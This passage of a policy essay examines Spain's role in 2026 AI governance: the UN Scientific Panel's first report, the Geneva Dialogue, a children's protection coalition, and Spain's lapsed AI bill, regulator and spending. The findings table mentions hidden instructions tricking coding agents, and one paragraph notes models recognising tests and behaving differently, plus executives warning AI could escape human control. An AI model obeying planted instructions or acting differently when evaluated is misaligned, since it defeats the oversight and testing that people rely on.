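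The investment figures offer some support for the critics. Private AI investment in Europe grew by only 7.2% in 2025, the first full year after the AI Act entered into force, while China's grew by 32.2%. However, the gap with the United States is much older than the Act. Haag finds that American companies attracted more than 470 billion dollars between 2013 and 2024, against roughly 50 billion in the whole EU. Britain, which had no equivalent of the AI Act in 2025, attracted 5.9 billion dollars that year. That was more than France's 4.4 billion or Germany's 3.9 billion, but the United States attracted about 48 times as much as Britain.

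Haag also reviews why companies in other rich countries use AI less than American ones, and points to too little computing power, too few skilled workers, limited access to finance and, especially in Europe, expensive electricity. These problems would hold Spain back with or without an AI law. Regulation may well add to them, particularly for small companies that cannot afford lawyers, but it is unlikely to be the main reason Spain is so far behind. By the same reasoning, helping to write the world's rules would do very little to help Spain catch up.

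## The first report and the Geneva Dialogue, June and July 2026

On 19 June 2026, eight weeks after the Madrid meeting, Bengio and Ressa briefed the UN General Assembly on the report they were about to publish. UN Transcripts records 35 speakers from the floor: 30 states, four groups of states, and the Holy See. The United States did not speak. Seven EU countries, including Estonia and Luxembourg, added their own statements to the EU's joint one. Spain did not, even though its government had just hosted the Panel and called itself a leader in the field.

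Costa Rica's delegate mentioned Spain as the other co-facilitator of Resolution 79/325. The delegate described the Panel and the Global Dialogue as the start of an evolving conversation, "not as a finished architecture", a more modest claim than Spanish officials had been making.

### What the co-chairs told the Assembly

Several delegations wanted the Panel to recommend policies. Bengio answered that it would not, because governments would then politicise it very quickly. He saw the Global Dialogue as the place for countries to add their own values and choices to the evidence. Later in the meeting, China's delegate still asked for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, and Kenya and the Philippines also wanted recommendations. India, by contrast, asked the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and to pay as much attention to AI's benefits as to its harms. Ressa was a little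 less clear than Bengio about the Panel's role when she said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

Ressa also explained how to read a report that 40 people have to accept. She said that members work towards the middle ground and that the most contested findings need the most evidence, so governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is probably right about the risks. But she also described a debate between members who stressed risks and others, many of them from developing countries, who looked for opportunities, so the need for consensus may have weakened the claims about opportunities as well.

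In Madrid, the members had discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion stalled the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and accept or reject it, and that the report would record any rejections at the end, so no member could veto the majority's view. According to Bengio, nobody used this procedure, because the members resolved every dispute through negotiation.

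### What the Panel found

The Panel called the document a *Preliminary Report* and subtitled it an "evidence-based assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* gives its length as 59 pages. About 39 of those are text, and another nine list 386 references. After a short introduction, the Panel sets out eight general findings, then covers the fields of its seven working groups, often repeating the same evidence.

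| General finding | Example the Panel gives |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them | The top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 |
| Only a handful of actors have trained the most advanced models | In 2025 US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13 |
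| AI's inputs and results are uneven between places and languages | People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers serve a small fraction of them |
| The AI divide is about influence as well as access | 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI |
| AI needs the right conditions to be useful | Eye screening of over 600,000 people in India worked because clinics followed up |
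| AI agents, which act with little supervision, change what governance must do | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| AI can erode a shared sense of reality | Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
| AI is transforming human rights, including children's | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |

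The first finding weakens confidence in much of the other evidence on AI safety. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise the test and behave differently, the problem Sánchez described in Madrid. The Panel wants private test questions, tests that require a model to carry out a task, and monitoring after release. It admits that such task-based tests cost more than question-and-answer tests and that few organisations have paid for enough of them.

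The table's count of 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives is out of date. The UN's advisory body made it in 2024, before the General Assembly set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Every UN member now has a formal place in the discussion, although many will lack the staff to use it.

According to the report, the benefits of AI depend heavily on how people use it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. But the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed in a later assessment. They had completed more exercises without learning the material, an effect that the guided tutor reduced.

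The members were least sure about rules. They found over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, but very little evidence about which ones work. This is awkward for Spain, which wants to help design the world's rules for AI, because the Panel could confirm that the problem Sánchez described is real but could not tell him which rules would solve it.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

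The Panel promises to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and it mostly does this by contrasting studies. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that institutions shape AI's effect on work. I think this conclusion is too hasty, because the American figure covers only young workers, while the Danish one, as the Panel presents it, is not limited by age.

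The members do not choose between forecasts of economic growth, which range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. They list seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, AI's environmental cost and the risk that it helps non-state groups make biological weapons. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late. In June, Bengio advised weighing what is at stake, since some mistakes are much easier to recover from than others.

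The report does not show where the Panel's members disagreed. It has no dissenting notes and, unlike the climate panel's reports, does not attach levels of confidence to its main findings. A claim based on a single paper can therefore look as solid as one based on many studies. The Panel should fix this in its next report, and can do so without a change to its mandate.

In a few places the members come close to prescribing policy. They call the move from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it "the most urgent governance shift required". They also describe a platform at the UN as "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion may be sensible, but it also suits the UN, which set up the Panel.

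The report also shows signs of haste. The Panel writes in its summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but its chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and only for the United States. The Panel also reports that monthly fixes of security bugs in Firefox rose from between 20 and 30 to 423 and calls this a 1,000% increase, but even from 30 the increase is about 1,300%. Neither error changes a conclusion. Ressa said the members had roughly a month to argue everything out.

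### How people received it

The most enthusiastic response came from António Guterres, whose welcome gave UN News the headline for *‘The science is here’* (2026). At the launch, he called the Panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He had proposed the Panel's members, so his praise is not independent evidence of quality.

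Other accounts stressed different parts of the report. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) led with AI outpacing governments' ability to regulate it. The press freedom group Media Rights Agenda emphasized that AI's benefits will stay unequal without investment and cooperation. Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by Bengio, repeated the co-chairs' description of the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) presented it as the first official assessment from a high-level mechanism for collaboration, and examined how the members had reached consensus.

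The sharpest criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues, who questioned the Panel's safeguards against conflicts of interest rather than its findings. Ressa had told the Assembly that members keep their disclosures up to date and that the Panel strictly limits who can see its documents. Her remarks somewhat strengthened the critics' argument because, if she was right, the declarations exist and the Panel could publish them.

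### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July, giving governments a chance to discuss the findings. Luxembourg had told the Assembly that its prime minister would attend, and Spain sent López.

The positions of the two leading AI powers were already known. The United States had voted against the Panel's membership in February and called the whole process an overreach. China had told the Assembly in June that it wanted the UN to lead on governing AI. Its delegate warned against an "AI Iron curtain", asked countries to share knowledge and open-source technology, and wanted help for poorer countries at the centre of the agenda. China's position was a matter of principle, but it also helped its diplomacy, since Chinese companies give away some of the best open models and many developing countries want them.

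On the first day, Guterres spoke about children, arguing that none should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI, according to RTVE's *La ONU propone un pacto para proteger a los menores* (2026). He also said that AI had reached a billion users in two years, while the internet had taken 15. This slightly altered a finding in the Panel's report, published no more than a week earlier, which gives the billion users and the 15 years but not the two years.

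The formal result of the two days was the co-chairs' non-binding summary, with its calls for more investment.

Spanish news coverage was more favorable to Spain than the record justifies. A headline from RTVE, the public broadcaster, described the Dialogue as driven by Spain. Notimerica's *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026), a news item for Latin American readers, credited Spain and Costa Rica jointly.

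### Spain's programme and the children's coalition

Notimerica reported on the eve of the meeting that López would speak in the plenary and take part in two side events. The first was about AI and multilingualism, particularly open language models, which a government or university can train further on texts in a language that large companies neglect. Spain promoted the second, on protecting minors from generative AI. It covered manipulation, harmful content, sexual exploitation through deepfakes, and algorithms that target children. Participants were to compare responsible practices and regulation from different regions.

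On 7 July Spain and its partners launched the International Coalition for the Rights and Protection of Children in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Press accounts differ on its size. Cofán (2026), in *Nace una coalición internacional para proteger a los menores ante la IA*, called it a Spanish initiative supported by about twenty countries. Europa Press' *Una veintena de países y entidades lanzan la Coalición Internacional* (2026) counted about twenty countries and organisations together. El País' *España se alía con una veintena de países, Unicef y la Unesco* (2026) gave about twenty countries in its headline but about twenty countries and organisations in its first sentence. The combined count seems more likely, which would mean the coalition has fewer than twenty governments.

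In its headline, El País named Spain, Unicef (the UN's agency for children) and Unesco (its agency for education and culture) as members of the coalition. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists the other kinds of member: governments, technology companies, campaign groups, educators and specialists in child welfare. The members have all committed to ensuring that AI respects children's safety, healthy development and rights. They take as their starting point the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which more countries have ratified than any other human rights treaty.

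The Convention contains legal terms that the coalition can use and that almost every government has already accepted. It helps less with the companies that matter most, which are American, because the United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it. El País describes the coalition as a working group, which can't force a company to change a chatbot. The coalition could still be useful if its members agreed on something specific, such as how to test a companion chatbot before children can use it.

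The coalition is separate from the pact to protect minors that the UN proposed in Geneva a day earlier. The coalition already had members, while the pact was still a proposal for others to take up. Several other groups were working on the same problem in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Initiative on children and AI or digital technology | Who was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Statement on protecting childhood in the digital space | The G7, to which Spain does not belong |
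| 6 July | Appeal for AI that is safe for children | More than 100 organisations |
| 6 July | Proposed pact to protect minors | The UN |
| 7 July | International coalition on children's rights and AI | Spain and its partners |
| 17 September | International coalition on children's exposure to harmful AI content | France |
| 10 November | Pledge to put children's rights at the centre of policy | More than 50 countries, including Spain and Costa Rica |

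The campaigners timed their appeal for the opening in Geneva. Euronews' *Profit over safety* (2026) reported their charge that AI companies were failing children, and Euronews' *Más de 100 organizaciones alertan de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) linked the appeal to the rise of companion chatbots. France's coalition, described in ABC Color's *Francia encabeza una iniciativa internacional para hacer que la IA sea segura* (2026), covers emotional dependence and manipulated sexual images, so it overlaps a good deal with Spain's. The November pledge came at the Paris Peace Forum. ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026) reports that five international organisations and about twenty campaign groups, foundations and companies joined the governments. France therefore hosted a much larger gathering of governments on this subject four months after Spain's launch,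 and Spain signed the pledge.

### Did hosting shape the results?

Spain had four clear priorities by the summer. Sánchez had spoken in Madrid about concentrated power and about nations meeting on an equal footing, and López raised languages and the protection of minors in Geneva. All four appear in the Panel's report, and other governments also raised them at the June briefing.

| Spain's priority | In the Panel's report | Who else raised it on 19 June |
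| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated power | A general finding, with a warning about "authoritarian capture" | Russia, Morocco, Bangladesh |
| Protection of minors | Part of a general finding, and a planned separate brief | The EU, France, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Iran |
| Languages and open models | A general finding on languages, and a page on open models | Latvia, Pakistan and Costa Rica on languages; China on open source |
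| Equal standing for states | A general finding on the capacity to influence AI | The Group of 77, Brazil, Iran, Costa Rica |

These June statements came too late to change a report due out 12 days later. They show that Spain's priorities were popular, so the Panel would very likely have covered them even if it had never visited Madrid. Developing countries had been asking for an equal say since the negotiations of early 2025, and the Panel could hardly have left out children or the concentration of computing power when its mandate was to assess risks and impacts.

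The closest match is on the American share of AI computing capacity, which Sánchez put at 74% and the Panel at 75%. It is also the easiest to explain. Sánchez's number matches a figure based on Epoch AI's data, and the study behind the Panel's number uses that data too, so the two could be this close even if Sánchez and the Panel had no contact.

The members' own work explains much of the rest. The Panel bases its main claims about languages on a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member, and dated February 2026, two months before the Madrid meeting. Tuka Alhanai, a member from the United Arab Emirates, co-wrote a study the Panel cites on African languages. Sonia Livingstone, the British member, has studied children's lives online for decades. The General Assembly appointed all three before Sánchez hosted any of them.

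Some passages in the report fit Spain's case badly. Sánchez blamed a handful of American companies, but the Panel also points to China and notes that a European firm, ASML, dominates the market for machines that make advanced chips. The members complain about the contradictory rules and compliance costs of national AI laws. They also argue that banning minors from all generative AI would cut them off from useful tools for education and health, which Spanish legislators may want to consider alongside their bill on social media and minors. The members' concern about languages is with Tigrinya, where a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", while AI serves Spanish, with its hundreds of millions of speakers, much better.

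The list of open models in the United Nations report includes Mistral for Europe, Falcon for the United Arab Emirates and two Russian models, but no Spanish one. One of the Russian models, GigaChat, belongs to Sberbank, which employs the Russian member of the Panel. Elsewhere the members list Sberbank's conference, AI Journey, among the places where developers and governments already talk. Possible signs of outside interests in the text therefore point more to a member's employer than to Spain, the host. This doesn't show that the Russian member wrote those lines, and GigaChat may well deserve its mention.

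A draft that changed after the Madrid meeting on a point only Spain was pressing would be better evidence of Spanish influence. The Panel has not published its drafts, and Spain's priorities were so widely shared that a match between them and the report reveals little. Sánchez may still have had a subtler influence. He addressed the members while they were choosing what to include, and his speech could have made some subjects feel more urgent without leaving an identifiable trace in the text.

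Hosting did affect how the members worked. The editorial group and probably the sign-off rule came out of the three-day Madrid meeting, without which the report might have been later, shorter or less coherent. Spain also got some publicity from a group photograph taken in Madrid, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put on its home page and kept there through the day of the launch.

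In Geneva, by contrast, Spain had a visible effect on the programme. It promoted an event and helped launch a coalition that might not otherwise have existed in that form. But it relied on a minister, some diplomats and a popular cause, all of which it would have had without the Madrid meeting. France, which had not hosted the Panel, launched its own coalition ten weeks later.

### The Panel's next work

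The Panel calls its first report a beginning and plans to follow it with shorter briefs on single subjects, including the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Broader briefs may cover space, quantum technology, courts, and financial markets. The members also want to consult outside experts more systematically and have offered to take on new tasks from governments.

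In June the EU's delegate had asked for briefs on nine subjects, including the environment and the impact of AI on children. Later in the same meeting, Ressa read out a list almost identical to the Panel's final one and said the members had already discussed it. The child safety brief, the item closest to Spain's interests, was therefore probably on the list before the EU asked.

The first full annual report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May. The members will have about ten months after the Geneva Dialogue to prepare it, compared with less than five months between their appointment and the first report. Bengio has asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings, so another country could soon host the panel, as Spain did in April.

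## Spain's own AI rules and plans, 2023 to autumn 2026

Spanish ministers cited the country's domestic AI record to support its claim to international leadership. When the cabinet sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2026, La Moncloa's presentation of it, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), called Spain a leader in AI and listed the Panel's Madrid meeting and the Valencia lab alongside AESIA, the national regulator. In August the government published a longer review, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), which is a useful but flattering inventory. For example, the ministry says the EU AI Act was approved during Spain's presidency of the Council, although the final votes took place during Belgium's.

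### AESIA

The cabinet approved AESIA's statute in August 2023, more than three months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which the agency would enforce. The agency is based in A Coruña and started work in 2024. Spain was the first EU country to set up a dedicated AI supervisor, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The Act does not require a new agency, so being first matters less than it sounds. Italy gave the work to its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies.

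The government made AESIA a centre for analysis, a supervisor and an "international reference", according to the trade news site CASADOMO (2024). The think tank that López launched in April 2026 is part of the analysis role. Supervision is the role that affects companies, because under the AI Act a national authority can demand a system's technical documents, test the system, and order the company to fix it or take it off the market.

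AESIA has no power over general-purpose models, because the European Commission supervises those. AESIA therefore could not have policed most of the corporate power that Sánchez complained about in Madrid, no matter how many inspectors Spain hired.

The agency's size is hard to establish. Its initial budget was about 5 million euros, not much more than the 3 million that Spain later gave the UN for the Valencia lab. In the Atlas, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital counts 83,437 digital training courses under way but gives no staff number or current budget for AESIA and lists no inspections or fines. AESIA does not appear to have announced a fine by the autumn of 2026. The government is keen to publicise firsts, so it would probably have mentioned one.

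### The EU duties in force by late 2026

AESIA also had less to enforce than Spain expected when it founded the agency. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapping. The EU partly met their request in 2026 with an amending law known as the AI omnibus.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
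| --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of new general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission can fine them since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse images | Added by the omnibus, from 2 December 2026 |
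| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

Enforcing the postponed duties is the core of a national regulator's work. Until they apply, AESIA can advise the maker of a hiring tool, for example, but cannot enforce the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

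The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital says Spain led the effort to add the two new bans. Spain pushed for them, but so did the European Parliament and other governments, especially after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of real people in January 2026. Even so, the bans are a more concrete result than anything Spain obtained by hosting the Panel, because companies across the EU have to obey them.

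### Twelve systems in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company work on a product with the authorities before the full rules apply. Spain created the legal basis for one in 2023 and invited applications in December 2024. According to the OECD, the organisers wanted 12 high-risk systems from different sectors and aimed the call at start-ups and small firms, which usually find compliance hardest.

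Each company applied with a specific system. Those the organisers chose received technical guidelines and expert help to meet the AI Act's requirements. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants, for instance, would have to check its training data for bias, keep records of how the tool behaves, explain its limits to employers, and make sure a person can overrule it. At the end of the pilot, officials would revise the guidelines based on what had worked and what had gone wrong.

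Spain met its target. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital reports that the pilot included 12 systems from 12 Spanish companies, in essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and medical devices. It also reports 16 published guides. These are probably more useful than the pilot itself, because any company can use them and no other EU country had tested such guidance on real products so early.

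The ministry says that early compliance gives the participants a competitive advantage. That was plausible when the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but after the postponement, the 12 companies had prepared for rules that their competitors could ignore for another 16 months or more. The Atlas has no figures on what compliance cost them or how many systems met every requirement, both of which would be useful to other small firms.

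### The AI bill

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each government must name its authorities and set rules on penalties within the Act's limits. Spain planned to do this through an organic law, the type its constitution requires for fundamental rights. Such a law needs an absolute majority in Congress, 176 of 350 votes, and Sánchez's coalition had far fewer.

The cabinet approved a first draft of the AI governance bill on 11 March 2025. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced that the bill would follow the urgent procedure, but the cabinet did not approve the final version until 26 May 2026, more than 14 months later. On 8 June the governing board of Congress sent it to the economy committee. Deputies had until 30 June to propose amendments (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

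The bill had four main parts:

- It divided supervision between authorities. In the 2025 draft, the data protection agency would oversee biometrics and border control, the judiciary's governing council would oversee AI in the courts, the electoral board would oversee AI in elections, and AESIA would take most of the rest.
- It set fines. The gravest breaches could cost up to 35 million euros or a share of turnover, as Economist & Jurist reports. The AI Act puts that share at 7% of worldwide turnover and, for large companies, uses whichever figure is higher. A company with sales of 1 billion euros would therefore risk 70 million.
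- It regulated when the police and other authorities may use biometric identification, and how future sandboxes would work. The 2025 draft also included a power to withdraw an AI system that had caused a serious incident, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Spain*.
- It put duties on the state. Each ministry would have an AI delegate, and the central government would keep an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures.

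None of this became law. Sánchez called an early election on 5 October, and the decree dissolving parliament took effect the next day. The bill lapsed, as González Senosiain (2026) points out in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. The bill had spent 441 days inside the government and 133 in Congress, so the government's slowness contributed more to its failure than the early election did. In the speech announcing the vote, Sánchez spoke one sentence about AI, which lasted about five seconds.

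Spain had a specialised AI agency, AESIA, but no national AI law when Italy, which had no such agency, passed one in September 2025, less than 17 months after the Italian government approved the first version. AESIA can ask questions and give advice, but without Spanish rules on offences and penalties it would have a weak legal basis for fining anyone.

The loss of the inventory matters to digital rights groups. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counts more than 300 parliamentary initiatives that lapsed with the dissolution. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had fought the state for years over BOSCO, a program that helps decide which households get a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had found errors in the program's results and wanted its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts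 agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025.

The case is hard to reconcile with Sánchez's demand that companies open up their algorithms. It also shows that a list of the state's own systems would be useful, because citizens can't challenge a program they don't know about. The government could probably have created such a list for its own ministries by decree, without waiting for Congress.

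One rule took effect on time. Since 5 October, the day Sánchez called the election, companies have had to explain in writing the algorithms they use in decisions about a person's employment, González Senosiain reports. Workers can use this rule immediately, whereas the AI Act's duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027.

### A minimum age of 16

A second bill, on protecting minors online, lapsed the same day, as laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral* (2026) reports. It would have barred children under 16 from social media, required platforms to verify ages effectively, and made parental controls compulsory on devices. According to El Cronista, an early draft would have created a virtual restraining order for people who commit crimes against minors online and made it a crime to spread sexual or degrading deepfakes.

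The new EU bans fill only part of this gap. They apply to AI systems and the companies that offer or use them, whereas the Spanish bill would also have punished a classmate who passed around a fake nude image. Italy's AI law already punishes people who spread harmful deepfakes with one to five years in prison.

Sánchez had made the age limit an international cause by announcing it at a summit in Dubai in February 2026. The technology industry reacted fiercely. Musk called him a tyrant. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, used the messaging app to warn its Spanish users that the plans could lead to a surveillance state. He argued that platforms would have to check everybody's identity, not only children's, and that making executives personally liable would push them to delete lawful posts. The government accused Durov of spreading lies and said that one man's power to message millions of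 people was itself a reason to regulate.

That reply was clever but did not address the privacy problem. The EU's planned digital identity wallet is a better answer. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital describes it as a way to prove a single personal attribute, so a teenager could show that she is over 16 without giving the platform her name. Durov's worry about overcautious deletion is harder to dismiss, because a platform that risks heavy penalties for leaving a post up and none for removing it has an incentive to delete when in doubt.

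Among the opposition parties, the PP supported the age limit and said it had proposed something similar before, while Vox opposed it. The main idea could therefore have won a majority, and the bill seems to have failed more for lack of time than for lack of votes.

### Public money, language models and computers

The record on capability is better, although the headline figures need care. La Moncloa's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024) promised 1.5 billion euros for 2024 and 2025, mostly from EU funds. The OECD breaks down the strategy's AI-specific public investment for the same two years:

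| Purpose | Million euros |
| --- | --- |
| Supercomputing | 50 |
| AI in the public sector | 21 |
| Services to help companies use AI | 17 |
| Research talent | 12 |
| Public language models | 10 |
| AI in the media | 10 |
| Total | 120 |

The total is 8% of the headline 1.5 billion. The rest presumably comes from broader programmes, such as grants that also pay for ordinary software or for training in non-AI subjects. The 1.5 billion is therefore a poor measure of what Spain spent on AI itself, though that does not make it false. Some of the later figures are even less credible. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital credits one training scheme with 2,972 courses and almost 3 billion euros, or about a million euros a course, which is probably a mistake.

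The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the language models, called ALIA, on text that is at least 20% Spanish and Spain's other official languages. Anyone may download and adapt them. The largest has 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, so it is small compared with the leading commercial models. Town councils, the Alhambra and the tax agency have begun to use ALIA.

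A public model like ALIA is a sensible purchase for a government that wants to process tax records or Basque-language forms without sending them to an American company. ALIA does not make Spain one of the countries leading AI development, and the Panel's July list of open models does not include it.

Spain, like Germany and Poland, has two of the EU's AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. But the 2024 plans aimed to take Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 past 450 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), while Germany's JUPITER reached 1,000 in 2025.

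According to Eurostat, 20.3% of Spanish companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. That is about the EU average, well above Poland's 8% and less than half of Denmark's 42%. Spain is far behind France and Germany in private AI investment.

The ministry prefers Stanford's "vibrancy" index, which combines many indicators and ranks Spain seventh in the world. It also cites a more revealing ranking, in which Spain came first for mentions of AI in legislative proceedings between 2016 and 2024.

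The government's largest computing project is a gigafactory, the EU's term for a centre with roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips. In June 2026 the cabinet approved 719 million euros, through the state investment company SETT, for a Spanish bid, according to Digital Watch's *Spain backs AI gigafactory to boost European technological sovereignty*. La Moncloa's *The President calls for public-private partnership* (2026) reports another 300 million euros for EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. Private partners would have to supply most of the total, which could exceed 4 billion euros.

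Pastor (2026), in *España dedicará 719 millones para construir una "Gigafactoría de IA"*, objected that the project, split between Madrid and Tarragona, would not be very "giga". In September, Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la gigafactoría de IA* (2026) found that Spain had reserved less money for the second phase than any other country in its category of the EU competition. In a speech to the technology industry, reproduced in La Moncloa's *Government allocates €180 million to accelerate the roll-out of artificial intelligence* (2026), López gave the general answer that Spain must increase its computing capacity if useful AI is to reach everyone. That is a good argument for adding capacity, but it does not address the complaint about the project's size.

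Román Orús, the Panel's Spanish member, co-founded Multiverse Computing, one of the companies at Sánchez's July meeting on the gigafactory. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital lists Multiverse among the companies in which the state has invested. This tie makes Orús's service in a "personal capacity" less simple than the ministry implied when it announced his appointment, though he can still be independent and nothing suggests that he has favoured Spain. A published declaration of interests would let outsiders judge the tie.

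### Plan IA360

On 21 September 2026 Sánchez announced Plan IA360, which La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360 y promueve un acuerdo de país* (2026) describes as a roadmap of concrete actions for the next 12 months. He called the election 14 days later. How much of the plan remained depended on how much each measure needed from parliament and whether its funding was already in place.

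| Measure | Is it new? | Public money | What it still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI voucher for small firms and the self-employed | A new scheme on an old model | 600 million euros announced | Rules for applying and a budget to draw on |
| National agreement with employers and unions | The government had floated it on 3 September | Little for the talks | A new law for most binding job guarantees |
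| AI teaching in schools | Partly | Unclear | Cooperation from the regions, which run the schools |
| Models for climate, health and energy | Yes, building on the work in Barcelona | Unclear | No new law |
| Gigafactory | No | 719 million approved in June | Success in the EU competition, and private partners |
| Stronger cyber defences | An expansion | Unclear | Probably no new law |
| Standards for data centres | The decree was already in preparation | Little | A cabinet decree |
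| More supervision of AI | Mostly no | Unclear | The AI bill, for penalties |

The clearest new promise was a voucher worth 600 million euros, which Europa Press' *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones* (2026) reports would help small companies and self-employed people adopt AI. Spain had already made more than a million digitalisation grants worth almost 4 billion euros in total, or nearly 4,000 euros each. At that average, the voucher would reach about 150,000 recipients, or about 5% of Spain's roughly three million businesses.

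The agreement with employers and unions was politically more ambitious. *Spain seeks national AI pact with employers, unions* (Borak, 2026) describes a "new social contract" covering jobs, data control, cybersecurity and sovereignty. *Sánchez carga contra los tecnoligarcas y anuncia un pacto de país* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the talks were to begin in October and cover guarantees for workers. By then the country was preparing for an election, and neither employers nor unions had much reason to make concessions to a government that might be out of office in two months.

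The plan included teaching school students how to handle AI, according to *Sánchez lanza el ‘Plan IA360’ y convoca a los agentes sociales* (Quintanilla, 2026). This measure needed the most time because teachers have to learn the subject first, but a 12-month roadmap gives them one school year.

### Can AI companies regulate themselves?

Sánchez justified the plan by arguing that self-regulation "no funciona" (doesn't work), according to Euronews' *Sánchez planta cara a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (2026). The timing helped him, because the heads of leading American AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown a few days earlier. They warned that the technology could soon improve on its own and escape human control, according to a Reuters story in Daily Maverick, *Spanish PM Sanchez says AI industry cannot be self-regulated* (2026).

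Their appeal partly supports his claim. If a company believes that everyone should slow down but keeps going because its rivals do, voluntary restraint has failed, and only an outside rule that binds all of them will help. But the appeal also fits poorly with his view that companies want no limits at all. Voluntary measures have done some good, since companies published frameworks for severe risks after the Seoul summit and laws in several places later built on them, so "self-regulation is not enough" would be easier to defend than "doesn't work".

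The alternative in Spain was incomplete. EU law already bound the makers of general-purpose models, but Spain's own penalties were still before a committee of Congress. Sánchez also spoke at the United Nations in New York that week, about two weeks before his government's AI bill lapsed. He could reasonably tell other leaders that Spain had helped create the Panel and backed the AI Act, but he had no finished national system for them to copy.

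### The data-centre decree

The standards for data centres were more likely to be adopted than the two bills. Sánchez wanted the centres to get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources and to accept limits on consumption. He said that Spain must not develop AI "behind citizens' backs" or in a way that drains their scarce resources. Spain has frequent droughts, and data centres can compete with farms and towns for water.

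A royal decree needs only the cabinet's approval, so the government could still adopt one after parliament dissolved. Its deadline was the election, because under the constitution a Spanish government then becomes a caretaker and must normally limit itself to routine business. Europa Press's *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N* (2026) reported on 8 October that the government expected to approve the decree soon and before the vote on 29 November.

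López also called Spain a pioneer in regulating AI and data centres that day. The description fits AESIA and the sandbox, but Spain had no AI law of its own, since the bill had lapsed two days earlier, and the data-centre decree was not yet in place.

The decree's strict energy rules could also work against the gigafactory by making Spain less attractive to investors. But Spain's plentiful solar and wind power makes an 80% requirement easier to meet there than in most of Europe. The rule might even help Spain by favouring places with cheap renewable electricity, provided that the Spanish grid can connect the new centres.

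### The Madrid Manifesto and Bria's warning

On the same day, 8 October, the government's International AI Advisory Council presented the Madrid Manifesto for responsible AI. The cabinet had commissioned the council's work in 2024. The council's president is the sociologist Manuel Castells, a former minister under Sánchez. The other signatories include the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Carissa Véliz, the researcher Kate Crawford, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet.

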